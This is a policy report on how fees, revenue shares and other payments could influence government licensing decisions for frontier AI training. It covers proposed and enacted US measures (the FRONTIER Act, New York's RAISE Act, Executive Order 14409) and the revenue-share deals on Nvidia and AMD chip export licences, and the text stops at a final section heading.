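# Fee and payment rules in licensing regimes for frontier AI training

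## What a training licence is and how money can reach the decision

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer makes one through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of data. A training licence is government permission that the developer must hold before starting a run above a set size or capability. As of late 2026, no statutory licence of this kind appears to be in force in the United States, though researchers and legislators have proposed several. Under any such scheme, a public official would make a decision worth a great deal to the applicant. Payments connected to that decision could take several forms, from an ordinary fee for reading the application to something close to buying approval. The scheme's drafters would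 have to decide which payments to charge and which to forbid.

### Licensing before training and licensing before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal. The white paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They compared frontier AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where firms need permission before doing something dangerous, must report regularly to the government and must follow safety rules. They proposed licensing for the highest-risk activities if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, but not for the models of 2023, which they thought were too weak to justify the burden.

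Anderljung and colleagues first considered a licence to deploy, or release a model widely, which is much like how drug regulation works. But they gave several reasons why this might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an insider can leak it. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups long before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment in practice. And some models may never go on sale, because the developer uses them to create intellectual property that it sells by other means. A licence to develop would cover these cases. Its conditions might include protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, and in the federal programme that registers and inspects holders of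 dangerous pathogens.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the comparison with drugs more sceptically. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test before it may go further, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether it may. The testing requirement and the veto reinforce each other, since a firm tests carefully when approval depends on the results. They argue that much about frontier AI fits this model badly, because the regulated product is hard to define, the possible harms are hard to list, and regulators see little of what developers do. Hardly anyone would take a failed drug for another use, whereas a model's weights are worth stealing, and this difference bears on when approval should be required. They therefore ask, without settling the matter, whether large training runs should need approval, along with some later modifications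 and the operation of large data centres.

When a developer applies for a training licence, the model does not yet exist, so the regulator cannot consider test results as it would for a drug. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a licensing process adapted from the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft designs. Before the run, the developer needs a "Training Authorization", which covers the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and verified safety and security measures. During the run, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. Afterwards, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator, if satisfied, issues a deployment card that sets the terms of lawful release. The decision before training therefore rests partly on forecasts, which leave room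 for judgement. An outsider would find it harder to spot a bought decision at that stage than the bought approval of a drug that had plainly failed its trial.

A regime could also require licences at other points, and each additional licence would add a decision that somebody might pay for. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketches separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. He also describes a single licence covering the whole process, and a deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it.

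### One application, from filing to renewal

Since no regulator has yet run such a process, the steps below combine Salvador's scheme with the ordinary routine of licensing agencies.

**Filing.** The developer submits its plans, forecasts and evidence of security. It also pays a fixed application fee for the review, whatever the decision. This fee is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but it could be a burden for a university or a new company. Anderljung and colleagues wanted requirements that new entrants could manage, and suggested public subsidies for smaller organisations' compliance costs.

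**Completeness check.** Staff confirm that every required document is there and put the file in the queue. Nobody has judged its merits yet, but its place in the queue is already worth money to a developer that is paying for a large cluster of reserved chips while it waits. A priority fee fits naturally at this stage, since it buys an earlier or faster decision and in principle leaves the test for a licence unchanged.

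In the technical review, engineers examine the security arrangements and the capability forecasts, perhaps with experiments on smaller models. Smith argues that the licensing body would need its own specialists, money and computing resources. Under cost recovery, the government sets fees to cover the regulator's spending, charged as a fixed amount, by the hour or as an annual levy. The developer may also pay an outside evaluator. In some proposals this is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety measures. Payments to evaluators may well be larger than the regulator's fees. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation the main cost of gatekeeping is the experiments that precede the agency's decision. If training licences follow that pattern, most of the money will go to the people who produce the evidence.

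The regulator decides whether to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A payment is outcome-contingent if whether it is owed, or how large it is, depends on that decision or on an audit finding. Examples are a charge due on approval, an evaluator's bonus for a clean report and a lobbyist's success fee. A revenue share, a percentage of sales paid to the government in return for permission to sell, works similarly over a longer period. There are no sales yet at the training stage, so the government would be taking a stake in a product that exists only if it approves the training. The developer might also make a contribution while its application is pending. A contribution is money or a gift to a candidate, party, political committee or public project, as distinct from a charge set by law.

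**Appeal.** A developer that is refused a licence may ask a higher official or a court to review the refusal. Mark and Scher think that approval regulation carries little risk under the constitutional guarantee of due process, but they advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to develop a model and when it begins. An appeal can carry a filing fee, and the developer could also offer to drop its case and pay money if the agency reverses the refusal.

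**Renewal.** The process starts again when the licence expires or the developer plans a bigger run. The developer would pay an annual levy in the meantime. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company depends on a stream of future approvals, so it has reason to behave well in front of the regulator, whose good opinion can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. An AI developer that often trains new models would be in the same position. It could earn the regulator's good opinion by testing carefully, or try to get it by spending money on the people who appoint and fund the regulator.

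### Access, timing and outcome

A payment can change whether the regulator hears an application (access), when it decides (timing), and how it decides (outcome). These effects need separate rules.

In a hypothetical example, one fee schedule for a licence charges every applicant $500,000 on filing and nothing afterwards, while another charges every applicant $100,000 on filing and a further $400,000 if the application succeeds. A successful developer pays $500,000 under either schedule. Under the first, the agency collects the same sum whether it refuses or approves an application, but under the second it collects five times as much from an approval. A legislature can consistently require a filing fee of either size and forbid any charge that depends on the licensing decision, which allows payment for access to the process but bars payment for its outcome.

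| Payment | Who receives it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | Regulator or treasury | Access |
| Cost recovery | Regulator or treasury | Access; outcome too, if the regulator's budget depends on having licence holders |
| Priority fee | Regulator or treasury | Timing |
| Outcome-contingent payment | Government, evaluator or adviser | Outcome |
| Revenue share | Treasury | Outcome, since only an approval leads to sales |
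| Contribution | Candidate, party, political committee or public project | Any of the three |
| Payment to an outside evaluator | Private evaluator or IVO | Outcome, through the evidence |

Charges for access or speed can also affect the outcome. If the fee to apply is high enough, only the largest developers can apply, which settles the outcome for everyone else. An agency that promises a decision in 30 days may skip a test that takes 60, while a long enough delay amounts to a refusal for a developer whose investors will not wait. Payment rules therefore have to account for a charge's effects as well as its name.

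### Regulatory capture

Even a regulator that takes no improper payment can be subject to regulatory capture, in which it drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. Anderljung and colleagues argue that if developers understand the technology much better than officials do, officials come to rely on the developers' account of it, and enforcement weakens. Their suggested remedies include independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, the rotation of staff between roles, and a "cooling off" period before former regulators work for regulated companies. They add that regulation can strengthen incumbents even where officials are expert.

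Smith wrote in early 2024 that knowledge of machine learning was concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. Carpenter and Ezell contrast the thin oversight of AI developers with that of banking, where US government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Cost-recovery fees could pay for the engineers whose absence makes capture likely, and they would charge the work to the companies that cause it. They would also make the regulator's budget depend on a handful of developers, each large enough that its departure or refusal to pay would leave a shortfall. There is no AI licensing agency to study, so evidence of how much this dependence influences decisions has to come from other industries.

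### Why bribery law does not settle the matter

It is tempting to think that the criminal law already keeps money out of licensing decisions. The main federal provision is section 201 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, and it contains two offences. Only one of them is bribery in the everyday sense, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bribery Of Public Officials*, an archived manual for prosecutors, explains. *Public Corruption*, a law review survey, breaks bribery into four elements:

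- someone gives, offers or promises a thing of value, or an official demands or accepts one;
- the official is a present or selected public official;
- the purpose is to influence an official act;
- the person acts with corrupt intent.

Bribery carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine that can reach three times the value of the bribe. The lesser offence, illegal gratuity, carries up to two years. It covers anything of value given to an official "for or because of" an official act, and prosecutors don't have to prove a corrupt exchange.

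A developer that promised a licensing officer $50,000 for a favourable decision would plainly commit bribery. The statute also covers a corrupt offer to the official to give something to "any other person or entity", so a promised donation to the official's favourite charity can be a bribe too. The gratuity offence has no such wording, so a donation that the developer makes afterwards as thanks, without any earlier understanding, is much harder to prosecute.

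Most of the payments in the table do not resemble bribes. An application fee, an hourly bill or a priority fee goes to the government under a published schedule, and the official who decides gets nothing from it. A revenue share may give the government a strong interest in approval, but the money goes to the treasury. An evaluator hired by the developer is not clearly a public official, although the statutory definition includes people who act "for or on behalf of" the United States in an official function, and might extend to an IVO with delegated powers. A campaign contribution is usually lawful, and to treat it as a bribe a prosecutor must prove a corrupt bargain. This is hard to prove, which is one reason some governments ban contributions by licence holders.

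The U.S. Supreme Court also narrowed bribery law in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). A businessman had given the Virginia governor Robert McDonnell and his wife $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits while seeking help to get state universities to study his company's nutritional supplement, according to Congressional Digest's *Opinion of the Court in McDonnell v. United States*. The court held that an official act must involve a formal exercise of government power. Setting up a meeting, hosting an event or making a phone call does not qualify on its own. The court vacated the convictions 8–0 and required the matter at stake to be specific and either pending or one that the law allows someone to bring before an official, according to SCOTUSblog's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Granting a training licence would clearly meet that test. An order that moved one developer's file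 up the queue probably would too, because it decides a pending matter. Bribery law would probably not cover a gift that bought only informal access, such as a meeting with the head of the agency.

*Snyder v. United States* (2024), also from the U.S. Supreme Court, concerned a different statute, section 666, which applies to state and local officials. The city of Portage, Indiana, bought five trash trucks from a local company for about $1.1 million, and the company later wrote the mayor a cheque for $13,000, which he called a consulting fee. The Court held, six to three, that section 666 prohibits bribes but does not make it a crime to accept a reward for a past act. A payment agreed before the act is still a bribe, even if it is handed over afterwards. Section 201 still forbids both bribes and gratuities for federal officials, so *Snyder* would matter chiefly if a state ran the licensing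 scheme. A state official who approved a training run and then accepted a cheque that had not been promised beforehand would be subject to state and local gift rules, and the Court noted that many states exempt campaign contributions from those rules.

The gratuity offence in section 201 applies only to payments "otherwise than as provided by law for the proper discharge of official duty", which leaves legislators to decide which fees a licensing regime may charge. If Congress wrote a priority fee or a charge on approval into a licensing statute, a developer that paid it as the statute directed would commit no offence, even if the charge gave the agency a strong incentive to approve.

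## What frontier AI laws, bills and federal practice say about fees

Two American texts clearly make developers of frontier models pay the government: a House bill of July 2026 and a New York statute that takes effect in January 2027. Both charge for registration, which does not involve a safety decision. Several newer proposals would require approval, but public discussion of them has focused on testing and the power to block a release, with little about money. Congress had passed none of these proposals by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules.

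### The registration fee in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the House bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

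A developer's duties grow with its size. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and must tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register. A developer is large if it and its affiliates have more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending is "very large" and must also retain an IVO. The June draft from which the House bill grew, called the Great American AI Act, defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, ArcaMax reported.

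Under the registration rule in section 4(k), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. The company must renew it every year, or sooner if a model is transferred or the information changes materially. The duty starts one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

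The bill requires the Under Secretary to collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection" but sets no dollar amount. This is a narrow form of cost recovery because the subsection covers only the register. The fee would pay for processing the statements and publishing the list of companies that have filed. Reading incident reports, licensing IVOs and doing the technical work behind an emergency order would need other funding, most likely from Congress. If the register needed ten staff at a full cost of $200,000 each and eight companies qualified, an equal split would come to $250,000 per company, a trivial amount for a business that has spent at least $1 billion in three years.

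Section 4(k) leaves it to the Under Secretary or other law to determine how the cost is divided and whether the agency keeps the fees it collects. Equal shares and shares based on revenue would both satisfy the wording. Federal agencies must by default pass money they receive to the Treasury, and nothing in the subsection clearly changes that. If the default applied, the fee would offset the government's expenses in its accounts without funding the Under Secretary's office, and the office would have less reason to care how many companies were on the register.

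A company that operates without a current statement, files false information or pays late owes $10,000 for each day. That is $3.65 million a year, or about 1% of average annual AI spending for a company at the bottom of the large tier. Other violations of section 4 carry penalties of up to $1 million a day each. Since the registration rule is part of section 4, a prosecutor might argue that the higher penalty applies to it too, although courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance with the whole section, so a company could not safely plan to stay off the register by paying $10,000 a day.

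### How registration differs from a licence

The register is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because a company submits no safety evidence and no official decides whether its next model is too dangerous to build. Section 4(k) is worded like a licensing rule, since it forbids development without a filing and a payment, but the Under Secretary has no stated power to refuse a complete and truthful statement. Every qualifying company gets the same access for the fee and cannot buy more.

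The register also would not reliably reach a developer before it trains its first frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and then has at least 90 days to register. A start-up could spend several billion dollars on training and still owe nothing if it had no product and therefore too little revenue to count as large. To turn section 4(k) into a training licence, a drafter would have to change these definitions and add a safety test.

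Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would have officials make decisions that are valuable to companies. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and may raise them but not lower them. A higher threshold would free a company just above the "very large" line from the duty to undergo an IVO assessment at least every six months. The Under Secretary would have to publish the reasons for a change and go through public notice and comment, so there would at least be a record of any change made to suit one company.

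Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce a stronger power, to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have to give the factual basis in writing, state what would lead to the order's withdrawal, and consult the Under Secretary, whose agreement is not required. A suspension order comes close to refusing a licence, except that it is issued after development has begun and the burden of justification is on the government rather than the developer.

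A company hoping to influence the outcome with money would therefore care about the thresholds and emergency orders, and have little interest in the registration fee. The bill's sections on rulemaking, transparency and verification do not bar a developer from making contributions while a decision on either is pending, which leaves the matter to general bribery, gift and campaign finance law.

The only explicit rule against outcome-contingent payment in these sections concerns auditors. A large developer may pay its auditor but "shall not condition any payment, or the amount of any payment, on the results" of the audit. This bars both a fee due only after a clean report and a bonus for one on top of a basic fee. A drafter could adapt the sentence to government charges by replacing the auditor with the regulator and the audit with the licensing decision. No such clause covers the Under Secretary's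 fees, but one would have little effect there, because registration has no favourable or unfavourable result.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that on 19 November she released a section-by-section summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but that the bill text was still not out by 26 November. Until the text is available, it is unclear whether the July fee clause survives unchanged. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reported that Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised version in early December, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

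### New York's assessments

New York has already enacted a charge of this kind. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their "required share". The rule applies from 1 January 2027 to companies whose models pass the same 10²⁶ threshold and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt for academic research.

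The money goes to New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house a new office to run the law. The department must assess large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover its operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs of administering the whole article. This cost base is much wider than the House bill's because developers will pay for the staff who read incident reports and write rules as well as those who keep the register.

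| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | RAISE Act, section 1428 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill, July 2026 text | New York law, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Who pays | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Costs covered | The register | The whole article |
| Division of the cost | Left to the Under Secretary | Pro rata, basis undefined |
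| Renewal | Every year | Every two years |
| Penalty for no statement | $10,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Penalty for late payment | $10,000 a day | An amount equal to the assessments owed |

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the law costs $6 million a year to run and covers three developers, with revenues of $50 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. Each would pay $2 million if the shares were equal. If the shares were proportional to revenue, they would pay $5 million, $900,000 and $100,000. The department could also base the shares on the number of covered models or the amount of computing power, and the office has general authority to write rules. If the office published a formula before the first bills went out, developers would have less room to bargain over their shares.

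This funding method changes one of the worries about regulators that depend on a few companies, because the office has no strong financial reason to keep any single company happy as long as several others can pay. If the $50 billion developer in the example, which pays five-sixths of the office's $6 million, left New York, the office would collect the same total from the remaining two. Under the revenue formula, their bills would rise to $5.4 million and $600,000. But those companies would then have a reason to press for a cheaper office. Section 1428 sets no ceiling on the total, so any ceiling would have to come from the state's budget process.

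Like its federal counterpart, the New York office keeps a register and publishes a list of the companies on it. It does not approve models. After notice and a hearing, it can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. If a company fails to transmit a required document, which might include the disclosure statement, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

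The RAISE Act has no rules on contributions or gifts by registered developers, no ban on payments that depend on an official decision, and no equivalent of the House bill's clause on auditors' pay. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the Act does not regulate how it pays them. These omissions are defensible for a register, because the fee does not depend on what the office thinks of a company's safety work. If New York created a licence, copying the fee without adding these rules would be a poor choice.

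### Proposals that would require approval

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and IVOs would do the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues compare the bill with rival proposals on testing, safety standards and the power to block a model. They do not discuss fees, so it is unclear from their account whether applicants would pay for review or whether the bill bars payments that depend on approval.

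These questions are more pressing under MONITOR than under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that applies for permission to release a model has already paid for the training run, and every week without a decision delays the revenue meant to repay it. It would have had less to lose from a refusal before training. Approval at the later stage rests on better evidence, but the applicant will also be willing to spend more to get it. A fixed fee due on filing would fit MONITOR easily, but a charge due only on approval would not.

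Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing frontier models. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

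SAFE would use evaluators employed by the government rather than the developer, which removes the most obvious way for money to influence the evidence. If Congress funds the evaluators, the programme depends on the annual budget. If developers pay for them by the hour, as some regulated industries do, they should owe the fee whatever the evaluators find. Limits on capability growth raise a harder problem. Regulators usually either grant or refuse a licence, but they can set a limit a little higher or lower, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company received a generous limit for technical reasons or because it had friends in the administration. A ban on outcome-contingent payments in such a scheme would need to cover the size of the limit as well as the approval.

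Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a complete ban, officials would have no permits to sell. But someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers, and a developer with a borderline system would pay a great deal for a ruling that it is not covered. If the law allowed exceptions by permit, every question about fees would return, with more money at stake because permits would be so scarce.

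The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has the clearest link between licensing and funding, because charter fees would fund the new National AI Charter Authority. Jayapal released the Act as a framework on 1 October and had not introduced it as a bill by late November. It borrows from the oversight of national banks and would require every AI company to hold a public charter, with reapproval every ten years. The authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion and Congress would approve the larger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

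If a company owes the charter fee only once it has a charter, the authority earns money only by approving companies. A fee on every application, or an annual levy on all charter holders with a reserve fund behind it, would weaken its incentive to approve. The division of labour between the authority and Congress is a more serious problem. Frontier developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so Congress would decide their cases, and its members, unlike civil servants, could lawfully accept campaign contributions from the executives and political committees of a company whose charter was pending.

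Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published his own outline on 30 November. Common Dreams reported that his ideas included compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models and, possibly, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. If a fixed wait applies to everyone and no official can shorten it, officials cannot sell faster treatment. Payment rules lose this advantage once the law lets an agency grant waivers.

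None of this was close to becoming law at the end of 2026. Democrats had won majorities in the November elections, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted that the new Congress would press for legislation on frontier model safety. The firm also thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

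### Executive Order 14409 and the charge of de facto licensing

The federal government has begun to review some models without a licensing statute. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026). A critique by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes the relevant section of the order, which does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

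Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The company could not offer its most advanced products for nearly three weeks, although it had no licence for the government to revoke.

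The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step by the administration creates a licensing regime, but says that the steps together amount to one and that experts across the political spectrum agree. The government says companies choose to submit models for review. Tam likewise writes that the administration has mostly preferred safeguards that companies adopt by choice, and gives as examples the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a framework for the government to run cybersecurity evaluations.

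Both accounts fit the known events. The order's disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises and leaves export control powers unchanged, so the government could restrict Anthropic's models under another law without contradicting the order. The restrictions show that officials can stop a frontier model from being available, which is the most important power in a licensing regime, but they do not show that every developer needs permission. Better evidence would be the treatment of a company that declined the review and released a strong model anyway. The review would be a licence in practice if export restrictions followed, and "voluntary" would be accurate if the government left the company alone.

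Legislators from both parties have complained that they cannot tell which test the officials apply. In June, House members asked the Commerce Department to provide the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its export decision by 26 June, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In an August letter, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues criticised the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard and its standards as opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand asked the administration to work with Congress on a public statutory framework so that companies would know the rules.

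Without a fee schedule, deadline or published test, it is hard for outsiders to notice when a payment has changed the result of a review. Bribery and gratuity law still applies to an official who sells a favourable review. The export control statute also forbids the government to charge for processing a licence application, although it has sought a share of sales revenue in return for some chip licences. But these laws were not written for an informal review of AI models. If one developer waits five days for clearance and another waits forty, the second model may be more dangerous, the reviewers may be short of staff, or the first developer may have given money to a project that the President cares about. A licensing statute could require the agency to record the reasons for each decision and how long it took, which would make it possible to check at least whether the money made the difference.

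The administration has also started to create costs for developers without legislation. Hashim and colleagues reported that the administration's "SI Force", a White House body for superintelligence policy, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act's ban on pay that depends on audit results does not apply to those contracts because the bill is not law, but developers and auditors could include the same rule voluntarily.

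In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would let developers pay independent evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspension difficult, since it went through one in June and was banned from the Pentagon in February.

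Even so, the arrangement would protect against some kinds of payment. Federal judges have secure tenure and salaries and cannot accept campaign contributions, and their court gains nothing from either outcome. But the protection would be one-sided, because the judge could act only if the Commerce Department brought a case. A developer that wanted to keep a dangerous model running would need to influence only the officials who decide whether to go to court.

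## Export licences for AI chips and the revenue shares paid for them

The Commerce Department decides whether American companies may sell advanced AI chips to China, but Congress has forbidden it to charge for considering their applications. In August 2025 President Donald Trump nevertheless announced that two chipmakers would pay the government a share of their revenue from licensed sales. The administration later raised the rate and collected the payment as a tariff. The resulting dispute tests how well a fee ban limits a government that wants the revenue.

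### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses), bans fees for export licence applications. Under section 1756 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), no fee "may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a licence or other authorisation, or of any other request made in connection with regulations under the Act. The ban would presumably also apply if a developer needed an export licence for an AI model, which the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic suggest could happen.

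Congress passed the Act in August 2018 in that year's defence bill. The subsection gives no reason for the ban on fees, and no court appears to have interpreted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The neighbouring provisions offer some clues, since they direct the Commerce Secretary to consult other agencies, decide quickly and explain refusals, and express Congress's view that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days. Free applications suit this system because the government wants companies to ask before they ship something sensitive, and a fee would give small exporters a reason not to ask. The ban also removes one financial reason to approve a sale, though it is a guess that Congress intended this.

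The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, may not charge applicants anything towards the cost of reviewing their applications. The kind of cost recovery that the FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act provide for would therefore be illegal for export licences.

Arms exporters, who deal with the State Department under the Arms Export Control Act, do pay fees. The U.S. Code requires arms brokers to register and pay a fee set by regulation, and Tom's Hardware reported that arms manufacturers pay an annual fee that does not depend on the value or sales of what they export. Congress authorised that fee and the State Department publishes the amount, but no statute or regulation provided for the first revenue share on AI chips.

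### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip to stay within earlier limits on exports to China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement was to last "for the indefinite future". The requirement also covered AMD's MI308 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

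In July the administration said it would approve H20 exports after all, as part of a deal with Beijing. The payment terms became public the next month. On 11 August Trump told reporters that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked him to release the chip, and that he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Trump first asked for 20% of the revenue, and they settled on 15%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. AMD was to pay the same share on the MI308.

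The BIS officials who issue the licences were not involved in the arrangement, and some career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news. One official said the licences did not include it as a condition. A White House spokeswoman said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the arrangement was legal. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing that any request for a percentage of revenue might expose the company to lawsuits.

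On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a second arrangement, for the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, according to Huang's later account to members of the House of Representatives, which Cameron (2026) reported from the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

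The administration carried out the deal with two documents in January 2026. On 14 January Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods when they threaten national security. On 15 January BIS issued a rule that it would consider applications to send such chips to China case by case, rather than presume that it would refuse them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

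The 25% is collected through a tariff and does not appear in the BIS rule. Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan, and the testing requirement means that chips bound for China must first pass through American customs, where the tariff is due.

### What the companies paid

The 15% share seems to have raised very little. Some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences by late August 2025, but the company said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had shipped no H20s under them. Its revenue from those licences eventually came to about $60 million, 15% of which would be about $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid that amount.

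The tariff on the H200 may have raised much more, though it took most of a year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, to which the H200 belongs. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company then stopped the shipments without giving a reason.

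A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, an estimate rather than a reported payment. Customs officers assess a chip's value at import, which may differ from its final price, and some of the chips could have been H20s.

| | H20 and MI308 | H200 and similar chips |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Share | 15% of revenue | 25% of import value |
| Legal instrument | None published | Tariff under section 232 |
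| Known Nvidia sales | About $60 million | Up to $2.4 billion in one quarter |
| Implied payment | Up to $9 million | Up to about $600 million |

### The inquiries of late 2026

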